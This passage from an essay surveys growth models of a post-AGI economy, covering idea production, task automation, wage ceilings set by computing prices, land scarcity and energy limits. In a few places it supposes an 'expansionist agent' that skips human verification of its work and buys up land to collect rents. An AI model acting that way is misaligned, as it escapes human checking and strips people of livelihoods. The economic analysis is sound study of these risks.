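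In Romer's model, skilled people divide their time between research and production. If computing power could do the research more cheaply, AI-run firms could own nearly all the new designs, and permanent patents would stop anyone from taking those markets back. But an inventor can't stop others from studying the patent for one machine and using what they learn to design a different one. An AI agent that fills one opening may therefore make it easier for everyone, including people, to create the next.

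### New tasks and the race with automation

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarizes Acemoglu and Restrepo's models as separating a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, from a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks increase the demand for labour. In the 2018 version, production uses a range of tasks of fixed width. Machines can do the older tasks, while people have an advantage in the newest. Each new task added at the top of the range replaces an old one at the bottom.

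Automation and the creation of new tasks can balance each other. If automation outpaces task creation, wages fall relative to the cost of machines. This makes it more profitable to invent new tasks for workers and less profitable to automate further, so task creation catches up.

The number of tasks that people hold depends on how quickly new ones appear and how long machines take to learn each one. If two new tasks appear each year and machines take twenty years to learn each one, people hold forty tasks at any time. If machines take only one year, people hold two, and the economy would have to invent forty tasks a year to keep people at forty. If AI can do a new task on the day it appears, people hold none, however many appear. The balancing mechanism also fails in that case, because cheap labour encourages inventors to create tasks for people only if there are tasks that people do better.

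Trammell and Korinek think machines must eventually be able to do every task a person can do, including tasks nobody has invented yet, because people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities for machines to reproduce. They also suspect that new work has historically been less novel than it looks, since many office professions could be seen as specialized descendants of the "scribe" or the "philosopher". But they warn that forecasts based on today's list of tasks may predict full automation too early, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing.

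Some tasks might stay with people because customers want a person to do them. The survey mentions a conjecture by Korinek that these could include childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. AI couldn't take over such tasks however skilled it became, but most of them are old, and it isn't clear that innovation adds many more. If computing power is scarce and earns more elsewhere, people might also keep tasks that machines could do, a case that Restrepo modelled in 2025.

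### How fast new ideas arrive

All three models need a supply of new ideas. Economists often describe it with an *idea production function*:

dA/dt = δR^λA^φ

A is the stock of ideas, R is the research input (people, computing power or both), and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how the output of new ideas scales with research input. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many new ideas, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if past ideas mostly help, and negative if new ideas get harder to find because the easiest discoveries come first.

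Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = δR^λ/A^(1−φ)

Romer set both exponents at 1, so A cancels out of the growth rate and a constant research effort produces constant growth forever. He wrote that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that growth would slow if past ideas helped less. In 1990 he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. Estimates since then suggest that φ is below 1, meaning that each advance makes the next percentage gain harder to achieve.

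When φ is below 1, the denominator grows as ideas accumulate. Growth can stay steady only if R^λ grows just as fast, which requires

g = λg_R/(1−φ)

where g_R is the growth rate of research input. If R stops growing, the equation for A has an exact solution, and the growth rate t years later is

g = g₀/(1 + (1−φ)g₀t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. As t becomes large, this approaches 1/((1−φ)t). Both g₀ and R have dropped out. A larger research effort leaves the economy with more ideas, but if the effort stays at a fixed size, growth eventually fades at the same pace.

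The table uses λ = 1 and φ = −2, which match a common estimate that λ/(1−φ) is about one third. Growth starts at 2 percent a year.

| Years from now | R constant | R jumps tenfold, then stays constant | R grows 6 percent a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

A tenfold jump in research input raises growth sharply in the first decade, but growth is back to 2 percent after fifteen years. By the end of the century, the stock of ideas has nearly quadrupled, whereas it would not quite have doubled with constant research input. Steady growth of 2 percent would multiply the stock by more than seven, but research input would have to rise about 400-fold by then.

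If AI does the research, R consists largely of computing power. A ceiling on computing would therefore slow the supply of new ideas as well as the production of goods. In the patch model, the colonizer survives only if turnover and growth together stay above a fixed rate. With R constant, growth falls below any fixed rate sooner or later. New varieties could then no longer support the colonizers by themselves, and the rest would have to come from turnover, which costs existing occupants their patches. (This assumes that the number of patches rises in proportion to A. That is true by definition in Romer's model, where A counts designs, but not in models where A stands for productivity.)

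How soon this would happen is much less certain than the table suggests. Trammell and Korinek note that the usual data can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to 1−φ, and the same ratio can come from two low numbers or two high ones. If λ is 0.1, 1−φ is 0.3 and R stays constant, growth falls only from 2 percent to 1.25 percent in a century. But with those values, a tenfold increase in research would raise the growth rate by only about a quarter. A ceiling on computing would therefore do little damage to growth only if more computing would have added little to it anyway.

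### More combinations than anyone can test

New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of ideas. Martin Weitzman argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than by the supply of them.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 ideas and innovates by combining them in pairs, which gives it about 500,000 pairs to choose from. If it can test 1,000 pairs a year and one in ten works, it gains 100 new ideas in the first year. Those ideas create about 105,000 new pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as the economy tested, so it will never run out of combinations. But while its testing capacity and success rate stay the same, it gains only 100 ideas a year, and its growth rate keeps falling. The same happens in the patch model when a landscape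 gains a fixed number of patches each period, and the colonizer in that model eventually dies out.

Charles Jones, in a paper on "recipes", similarly describes research as evaluating combinations of ingredients and learning how productive each one is. Because a recipe can include or leave out each ingredient, N ingredients give 2^N possible recipes, and 300 ingredients give more recipes than there are atoms in the observable universe. If researchers picked recipes at random and only the best one counted, the thousandth recipe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating all the earlier ones. Improvements can therefore become rare even though the supply of combinations is practically infinite. Researchers don't pick at random, though, and AI may help by choosing better candidates as well as by producing more.

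#### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, provides some evidence on where the limit lies now. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). The scientists also spent a lot of time checking AI output and reported a shift towards safer questions.

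This fits Weitzman's account of where the constraint is, but it is little evidence of how tight the constraint is. The list of untested pairs in the example grows every year, even in good years. A scientist whose backlog has grown may be running more successful tests than ever. Some of the waiting hypotheses may also be poor ones that nobody would have written down when doing so took effort. Finding out whether openings are becoming more frequent would require counting the tested ideas that led to new products. The tilt towards safer questions is perhaps more worrying for the frontier, because safe questions seem more likely to improve existing products than to open new markets. Codreanu told Gamble in an interview that discovery still depends on kinds of task that AI may not yet do very well.

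The constraint varies by field. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI is better and cheaper than people at nearly every computer-based scientific task. Selection, physical evidence and validation would then become the scarce inputs. Mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science are exceptions because researchers can search for results and check them entirely on a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise credits formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can verify a proof, with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. AI could come closest to sustaining innovation alone in these fields. But proving a theorem doesn't by itself create a market, and most goods people buy require someone to build and test a physical thing.

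Drug discovery shows the difference. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI can propose many new candidate molecules, but testing remains slow and expensive, and scientists are unlikely to pay for a test without good reason to expect a result. More computing can't make patients respond to a treatment sooner, but it can help with some other parts of testing. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives the example of software that reads health records to find patients for clinical trials.

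#### Testing as human work

If testing is the scarce step, people might earn a living from it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an economy in which the cost of recombining existing knowledge falls towards zero, while the cost of verifying results stays tied to human time. Income then shifts towards people who can check what AI agents have done or who will accept liability for it. This work would be a new niche that expands with the frontier, and the expansionists' argument would depend on it.

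Catalini and colleagues don't expect the human niche of verifying AI output to be secure, though. Experts learn to judge work by first doing the routine version of it, which AI is taking over. Experts who write down what they know also provide training data for their own replacements. Firms can profit from using AI output that nobody has verified, because others bear much of the risk. An agent trying to expand quickly would have the same incentive. If it skipped verification, it could fill openings faster than people could check them, and it wouldn't need human verifiers.

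### Whether AI can keep research growing

So far, R has stayed fixed or followed a path set in advance. But AI could raise R by building more computers or improving their software, and better research could then produce better AI. Economists disagree about whether this would sustain innovation or only boost it temporarily.

The boost could be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, the virtual workforce would grow about sixteenfold in a little over three years.

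Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of the feedback loop. Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Let A now stand for the quality of the algorithms. With a fixed stock of computers, the effective research input R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

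g = δ′A^(λ−(1−φ))

where δ′ is a constant that includes the amount of hardware. If λ is greater than 1−φ, growth accelerates as A rises, even with no new computers. If λ is smaller, growth fades, though more slowly than when R is constant. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the ratio λ/(1−φ) is above or below 1. The estimate of one third for the whole economy is far too low for an explosion. For software alone, estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite put the ratio above 1, so a ceiling on hardware might not slow software research for some time.

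The ratio doesn't have to reach 1 if extra output also pays for more research. Under the general condition in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In Trammell and Korinek's version, the ratio has to exceed 1−α, where α measures how strongly output responds to more capital, meaning machines and buildings. With α at one third, as in a fairly typical economy today, the threshold is two thirds, so a ratio of one third falls short. If machines could do nearly all production work and α rose to 0.95, the threshold would be 0.05, and the same ratio would be enough. Whether AI can sustain innovation thus depends heavily on whether it can do ordinary work in addition to research.

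Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine feedback between research fields with feedback through the economy. In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, a point at which the equations give infinite output. The 5 percent figure is strikingly low because the slow physical tests are in those other sectors. But the six-year result depends on the trends in AI progress continuing while growth speeds up beyond anything in the data behind them.

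#### The case for bottlenecks

One objection is that researchers can't do some work in parallel. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten million virtual researchers may not finish a series much faster than ten thousand would. Trammell and Korinek show that in the extreme case, growth approaches a maximum that no amount of research input can raise. Innovation would then continue at a steady rate, which would keep creating some openings but wouldn't produce explosive growth. They add that better AI might raise the maximum, for example because large AI systems could share information more easily than separate human brains can.

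A shortage of data could also slow research. Some improvements come from experience with real customers and machines, and the supply of that experience grows with the economy, not with the number of virtual researchers.

The most general objection is that AI doesn't speed up every step of research. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of the work on a new product instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before. Development becomes ten times faster, but further improvements in AI on the first nine tenths make no difference. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that AI use is still uneven in this way. In more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but everyone in the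 sample had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they probably weren't typical.

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the example, the last tenth would have to keep shrinking. If it halved every year, the pace of development could double every year. The disagreement is about how fast the remaining steps are automated, which the models take as an input.

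In his own work, Charles Jones has contrasted explosive futures with ones limited by bottlenecks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios that range from "modest" to "extreme". In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. Economists who know these models well still consider such different outcomes, which suggests that the theory can't yet narrow them down much.

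Even explosive growth wouldn't settle the long-run question. It would open an enormous number of niches in a short time and use up the easier ideas sooner. But infinite output is impossible, so some limit must eventually stop R from growing. If φ is below 1, the rate of innovation would then fade as in the table. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion for an economy that can't do without some limited natural resource, where growth eventually slows if λ is smaller than 1−φ, even with all work automated.

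#### Slow organizations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect this to happen only as fast as people and organizations change. They present this as a thesis for a new research organization to investigate, not as the result of a model. The thesis seems plausible for many openings. A new medical service needs regulators to approve it, hospitals to reorganize around it and insurers to pay for it, and having the idea sooner doesn't speed up any of these steps.

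If they are right, new markets would open slowly even when there are plenty of good ideas. But the same slowness would protect the existing human niche, since a hospital that takes years to adopt a new service will probably also take years to replace its staff. People would also have more time to notice and respond if an expansionist agent were taking over.

The delay would be much shorter for AI-run firms that sell mainly to each other, because they could start and abandon lines of business without waiting for a human customer. New activity might then grow fastest in markets where people take no part, much as it does in Ely and Szentes's model of machines that make more machines.

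## Growth models on human work when land, energy or computing is limited

Even if an AI system did everything better than people, it might still leave some work to them, because the computing power needed to replace a person could earn more elsewhere. People would then keep the tasks that weren't worth automating. The nearest parallel in the ecological models is Kisdi and Geritz's weaker species, which lives on sites that the stronger one has too few seeds to reach.

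*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a growth model that extends the task models Restrepo developed with Acemoglu. In the model, people keep some work, but their share of income shrinks toward zero. The model assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce, so it would need changes to describe an economy short of land or energy.

### Work that growth depends on

In the model, people and computers can both do any kind of work. If people put L hours into a task and firms give it Q units of computing, the amount of work done is

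X = L + Q/α

where α is the computing needed to replace one hour of human work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). For a therapist α might be enormous, because it could take a great deal of computing to make up for the missing human touch, but it would not be infinite. Restrepo also assumes that the total supply of computing is limited at any moment but grows without end.

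*Bottleneck work* is essential for growth. Output can grow without limit only if the amount of this work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed in amount, without becoming ever more valuable, while the rest of the economy grows. His examples include crafts, hospitality and design.

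Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people deliver food, a fixed number of people means a fixed number of deliveries, while computers keep expanding everything else. Each extra delivery therefore becomes more valuable, until it is worth more than the computing a machine would need to make it. If a delivery takes more computing (a larger α), this happens later, but it still happens. People may keep delivering food alongside the machines, but the economy no longer depends on them.

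Supplementary work can turn out differently because its value levels off. Suppose an hour of pottery never becomes worth more than $20, and the computing that could replace the potter would earn $50 elsewhere. Nobody will automate the pottery, however much computing there is. In Fortune's (2026) summary of the argument, most human work isn't important enough to bother replacing. But the potter keeps the work only because it pays too little to be worth automating. Restrepo offers the lists of tasks only as illustrations, and if all work turned out to be bottleneck work, machines would do some of everything.

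### The ceiling on wages

An employer won't pay a person more than it would cost to rent the computing that does the same work. The most a person can earn per hour is therefore

w = A × α

where A is the price of a unit of computing. In the long run, people who compete with machines in bottleneck work earn exactly this amount, and people in work that machines have left alone earn less. Among the tasks they can do, people who compete with machines earn most from the one that would take the most computing to replace.

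Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 per second at the precision common in AI work, so matching a brain would take 10 to 1,000 of them. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November 2026. The table shows the resulting ceiling on hourly pay and how it changes if computing gets cheaper.

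| Price of an H100's work for an hour | Ceiling if a brain does 10^16 operations per second | Ceiling if it does 10^18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.95 | $29.50 | $2,950 |
| 30 cents | $2.95 | $295 |
| 3 cents | 30 cents | $29.50 |
| 0.3 cents | 3 cents | $2.95 |

The choice of price measure matters much less than the uncertainty about the brain's computing power, which is a factor of 100. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses $2.40 as the opportunity cost of an H100-hour, and the median advertised rate in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) was $3.53. These would put the lower ceiling at $24 and about $35. Even the higher estimate doesn't protect wages for long if computing prices keep falling. If they halved every two years, they would fall a thousandfold in about twenty years, and the higher ceiling would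 then be $2.95 an hour.

The brain may also be a poor guide to α, because software could do a job with far less computing than a brain uses. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates that language models' reasoning takes only 10^11 to 10^13 operations per second. At the top of that range, the wage ceiling for reasoning work would already be about 3 cents an hour. Employers still pay people far more than that to think, presumably because the ceiling applies only once AI can do the whole job, and for most jobs it can't yet.

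Better software lowers the ceiling even when chips are getting more expensive. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rental prices and the prices of AI tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) moved in opposite directions this year. The rental price alone therefore doesn't show whether the ceiling is rising or falling.

In Restrepo's model, the price of computing eventually stops falling and settles above zero, and so do wages. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, doubling the supply of computing doubles everything growth depends on, so an extra unit of computing remains as useful as before. The model doesn't show which row of the table that price would be closest to.

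The transition could be smooth or rough, depending on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least of it, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, each breakthrough lets machines take over a task immediately. People whose last remaining task is automated this way suffer a sudden pay cut, because they lose the premium they earned as the only ones who could do it.

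### Why labour's share of income tends to zero

If all work is bottleneck work, total output eventually becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where H is the computing it would take to replace everybody. Labour's share of income is then H/(Q + H). Since H is fixed for a fixed population and Q keeps growing, the share tends to zero. Supplementary work doesn't change this, because its pay is under the ceiling too.

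With eight billion people, H is between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 operations per second. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22, which is 8,000 to 800,000 times smaller. If capacity doubled every ten months, as the total for Nvidia chips has been doing, it would reach H 11 to 16 years later. Labour's share could then be at most a half, and that limit would roughly halve with each further doubling of capacity.

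This can happen without people's wages falling. In the growing landscape with no evictions, the competitor likewise kept gaining patches while its share approached zero.

### When computing runs out of things to do

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the common comparison that AGIs will be to people as people are to ants. Some argue that AGIs would still find it useful to trade with people, since even a very capable system has opportunity costs. Large cloud companies already face such costs. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, those that develop their own AI have to ration computing between that work and renting it out, depending on which is worth more.

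Limited computing protects human work only while the computing has more valuable uses, so the protection depends on the frontier staying open. Garicano (2025) makes this connection explicit in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, using a model adapted from one by Ide and Talamàs. In the model, the economy has a stock of problems ready to be solved. If there are more problems than the available computing can handle, computing has a positive price and people earn money by saving it.

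If there is more computing than there are problems, some of it goes unused and its price falls to zero. AI that can work alone replaces everyone who knows less than it does, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems. People who know more than the AI keep some work on the problems it can't solve. If every problem still needs a human at some step, all the income goes to people instead. Garicano gives the example of radiologists, whose pay and employment have reached record levels even though AI beat them on some benchmarks years ago.

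New problems can keep the price of computing above zero if they are cheap enough to create. Creating one means turning a vague need into a task that an AI can attempt, by specifying it, supplying the data and arranging to check the result. Suppose solving a problem is worth $100, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, and preparing each problem costs $30. Each attempt is then worth $80 on average, which leaves $50 to pay for computing. Firms keep preparing problems until all the computing is in use. If preparation cost $80 or more, firms would have no reason to prepare new problems, and the price of computing would fall to zero.

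Garicano assumes that preparing a problem costs the same no matter how many problems firms have already prepared. That seems optimistic, because firms would probably start with the easy ones, and some new activities need land or electricity. If the cost rose from $30 to $79, computing would earn only $1 per attempt, and the wage ceiling would fall by 98 percent. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a recent oversupply of chips, but a few weeks of surplus is weak evidence that the economy is running out of uses for them.

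The opportunity-cost argument also applies only to work. An agent whose computing earns a great deal elsewhere has good reason to leave an accountant's job alone. It has no such reason to leave the accountant's land alone, because the more its computing earns, the more it can pay for somewhere to put it. (Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument about whether a superintelligence would spare the Earth's sunlight.)

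### Adding land to the model

Restrepo proves that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI. If they did, some of them could leave, set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The forum user parrotrobot explains the result the same way, but notes that the argument works only if people don't have to compete with machines for things people can't produce, such as land or energy. Restrepo accepts this limitation. A zone without AGI would need land and energy, and its members would have to outbid data centres for them. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) likewise comments that Restrepo's results hold only if AI can also replace materials, space and energy.

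Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, starts from a production function that includes land:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Here A is the level of technology (not the price of computing), L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The wage is what one more worker adds to output:

w = aA L^(a−1) K^b W^c

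Barnett counts AGI systems as labour because he defines them as able to do any job a person can. If labour and capital both grow by a factor s while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by s^(a+b−1), which equals s^(−c). With a land exponent c of 0.1, a hundredfold rise in both cuts wages to 100^(−0.1), or about 63 percent of their former level, unless technology improves.

The next table uses illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and holds technology constant.

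| What grows a hundredfold | Wage | Rent per acre | Land that an hour's pay can rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital only | 4 times as high | 4 times as high | Unchanged |
| Labour only | 16% of its old level | 16 times as high | 1% as much |
| Labour and capital | 63% of its old level | 63 times as high | 1% as much |

Many people could survive a 37 percent pay cut, though it would be painful. But rent would rise so much that an hour's pay would rent only a hundredth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't change that fraction in this model, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion, though it could still help people get more food or housing from each acre. Anyone who needs a lot of land, such as a farmer who rents, would be in trouble even if wages held steady.

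Land would lower Restrepo's wage ceiling in a similar way. If it entered his model with the same exponent, each hundredfold increase in computing would eventually cut the price of computing, and therefore the ceiling, to 63 percent of its previous level. This would happen even if computing and ideas never ran out.

### Barnett's two regimes

Whether wages fall depends on how fast technology improves. In the example, technology has to become about 58 percent more productive to keep a hundredfold rise in labour and capital from lowering wages. If the rise took twenty years, technology would have to improve by about 2.3 percent a year.

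Barnett thinks this is plausible in the first of his two regimes, when technology is still far from its physical limits. A larger population of AGIs and people then produces more innovation, which may raise wages faster than scarce land lowers them. Wages could still fall temporarily if AGIs multiplied faster than the factories and infrastructure they work with. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a huge planning effort. The "labour only" row of the table shows the extreme case.

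In the second regime, technology is close to its limits and innovation has nearly stopped. Barnett argues this must happen eventually because even 1 percent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. From then on, adding more AGIs and capital lowers wages.

Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below what people needed to live on, some people died of hunger, and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AGIs that can replace people remove this floor on wages, because wages can then fall to the cost of running a machine. Ten H100s draw about 7 kilowatts, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an eight-hour day costs $5.60. A machine as efficient as the human brain, which uses about 20 watts, would use less than two cents of electricity in the same time.

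Barnett guesses that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. These are personal judgments rather than results of the equations, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer dealing with people. The 2045 estimate depends heavily on how soon AI can do all physical work, since the argument assumes that AI can replace people completely.

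### Replies to Barnett

Critics of this argument question whether AI should count as labour. Companies buy it as they buy machinery, and wages have risen through two centuries of mechanization even though many machines replaced workers. In the table above, a hundredfold increase in AI quadruples wages if AI counts as capital but cuts them by 84 percent if it counts as labour.

The capital row seems right for machines that still need a person to work with them, because each person becomes more productive as machines multiply, while the labour row seems right for machines that can work alone. AI will probably remain a mixture of the two for some time. Critics expect people to move into directing teams of AI systems, and to keep jobs that require a licence, great reliability or human contact. This is a good reason to doubt the 2045 forecast, but a weaker objection to the long-run argument, which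 is about systems that can also do the directing.

Another reply is that the physical limits are extremely far away, and that a civilization near them would be so rich that nobody would care about wages. Such a civilization would be rich in total, but people without property would still need some claim on that wealth. Wages could also start to fall long before innovation stopped, once technology improved too slowly to offset the scarcity of land.

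In Ely and Szentes's model, machines buy from other machines, so the economy can keep producing even if people have no money to spend, a possibility that some critics also doubt.

### Gains from trade without a living wage

People often object to predictions like Barnett's by appealing to *comparative advantage*. According to this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specializes in what it can produce by giving up the least.

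Suppose a machine can process 100 insurance claims or clean 50 rooms in an hour, while a person can process 2 claims or clean 10 rooms. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to clean a room it could process 2 claims, while the person could process only a fifth of a claim in the time they take. If the person spends an hour cleaning 10 rooms, the machine can process 20 more claims. The person and the machine's owner both gain if the person's pay for that hour is between the value of processing 2 claims and the value of processing 20.

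The principle guarantees that range, but as Barnett points out, it is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. If processing a claim earns a dollar, the person can make up to 20 claims' worth, or $20, an hour. If machines become so plentiful that a claim earns one cent, the person can make at most 20 cents an hour. Comparative advantage is the same in both cases, since the machine still gives up 2 claims per room.

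The guaranteed gain from trade is also measured against working alone, which may get harder. Suppose a farmer grows ten sacks of grain a year on a rented field, pays three in rent and needs six to live on. If data centres push the rent up to five sacks, the farmer keeps only five. A job that pays five and a half sacks would then be better than farming, but still not enough to live on.

Restrepo considers a different version of the objection, that machines should specialize and leave some bottleneck work entirely to people. He replies that the principle doesn't require full specialization when one trading partner is very large. A large country makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. In the example, a large population of machines would clean rooms as well as process claims. A room would trade for 2 claims, and the person would earn the equivalent of 20 claims an hour, the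 top of the range. This equals Restrepo's wage ceiling, since it is what the machine time the person replaces would earn.

Simple examples of comparative advantage also assume a fixed number of workers on each side. But owners can build more machines whenever a machine earns more than it costs, so people can't count on a shortage of machines to protect their jobs.

### When computing itself is limited

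Restrepo's model assumes that computing grows without end. Bara changes this assumption and separates physical work from mental work. Bara starts from *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, often take far more computing than things they find hard, such as logic. Bara estimates that dexterous robot work takes 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, at least a hundred times the figure for reasoning.

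If computing stops growing before there is enough to automate an essential physical task, people keep doing that task and earn a positive share of income. The same happens if computing grows forever but an essential physical task is impossible to automate. When output depends on mental and physical work with exponents of 1 − β and β, labour's share settles at β. If β is one half, people would eventually earn half of all income even though machines did all the mental work.

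It is hard to believe that any task will stay impossible for machines forever, because human bodies are physical systems too. A limit on computing is more plausible, but it would have to be low enough to matter. Restrepo cites a long-run limit of 10^54 operations per second, which would let machines do all of today's physical work many times over.

Bara gives a numerical example in which computing grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, and in between labour's share is a half. These dates are unreliable because the example starts with 10^22 operations per year, but the capacity estimate behind that number is per second. With a full year's worth of operations at that rate, machines would take over physical work after about six years. The example also has only about half a million full-time workers. With both corrections,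 using a workforce of 3.5 billion, roughly the world's, the takeover of physical work would come after about fifty years. The mechanism stays the same, but the time between the two takeovers is very uncertain.

A limit on computing therefore helps workers by making the AI they compete with more expensive, which raises the wage ceiling, while a limit on land hurts them by making the things they need more expensive. A shortage of energy does both, since data centres and households use the same electricity. If it stopped the growth of computing, people might keep their jobs and still struggle to pay for heating.

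Investors could stop the growth of computing before any physical limit did. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that capital can take over all income only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers require to postpone spending. Diminishing returns, for example from scarce land, would eventually break that condition. Rapid progress also makes last year's chips lose value quickly, and investors need to be compensated for that loss. The price of computing is therefore unlikely to stay below the cost of supplying it for long. This limits how far the wage ceiling can fall, though as with Barnett's machines, that limit may be far below what a person needs.

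### Who owns the land

Low wages don't have to mean poverty. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government support or charity. Restrepo goes further in a footnote, arguing that even when land is scarce, wages and land rents combined would rise after AGI. He concludes that people as a group can't lose, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

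In the earlier example, output starts at 100, of which 60 goes to workers, 30 to owners of capital and 10 to landowners. After labour and capital grow a hundredfold, human workers earn about 38 in total and landowners receive about 631. If people still own all the land, their combined wages and rents rise from 70 to 669. But for people who own no land, income falls from 60 to 38, while the rent they pay rises 63-fold.

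People's livelihoods would then depend on keeping the land. An expansionist agent could buy it piece by piece at prices the owners were glad to accept. Sellers who invested the money well could remain rich, but those who spent it would have neither land nor a wage they could live on. The agent would collect the rents and could use them to buy more land.

Governments could share the gains in other ways. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and distributing the proceeds. Both would need political support from people whose work the economy no longer depended on. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of computing might gain enough political power to stop paying people even what their work is worth. Barnett accepts that people could lose their property through expropriation or violent revolution, and might then be unable to support themselves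 by working.

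## Physical estimates of how long expansion into space could last

Expansion into space could relieve the land shortage in Barnett's model, but only for a surprisingly short time if the economy keeps doubling. This is true even though the Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as Earth receives and there are billions of other stars.

### Counting the doublings

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10^13 watts. The sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 8,600 times as much, so energy use could double about 13 times before matching it. The Sun's whole output is about 1.9 × 10^13 times current use, or 44 doublings. Capturing all of that output, rather than only the sunlight that reaches Earth, would multiply the energy supply by two billion but allow only 31 more doublings.

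The dates depend on how fast energy use doubles. It grew by about 2.1 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, a rate that doubles it every 32 years. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the economy as a whole has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly once a year. The table counts from 2026 and includes two limits from waste heat.

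| Limit | Doublings | Doubling every 32 years | Every 15 years | Every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6°C | 9 | 2320 | 2160 | 2035 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 42°C | 12 | 2420 | 2210 | 2038 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 2450 | 2220 | 2039 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 3450 | 2690 | 2070 |

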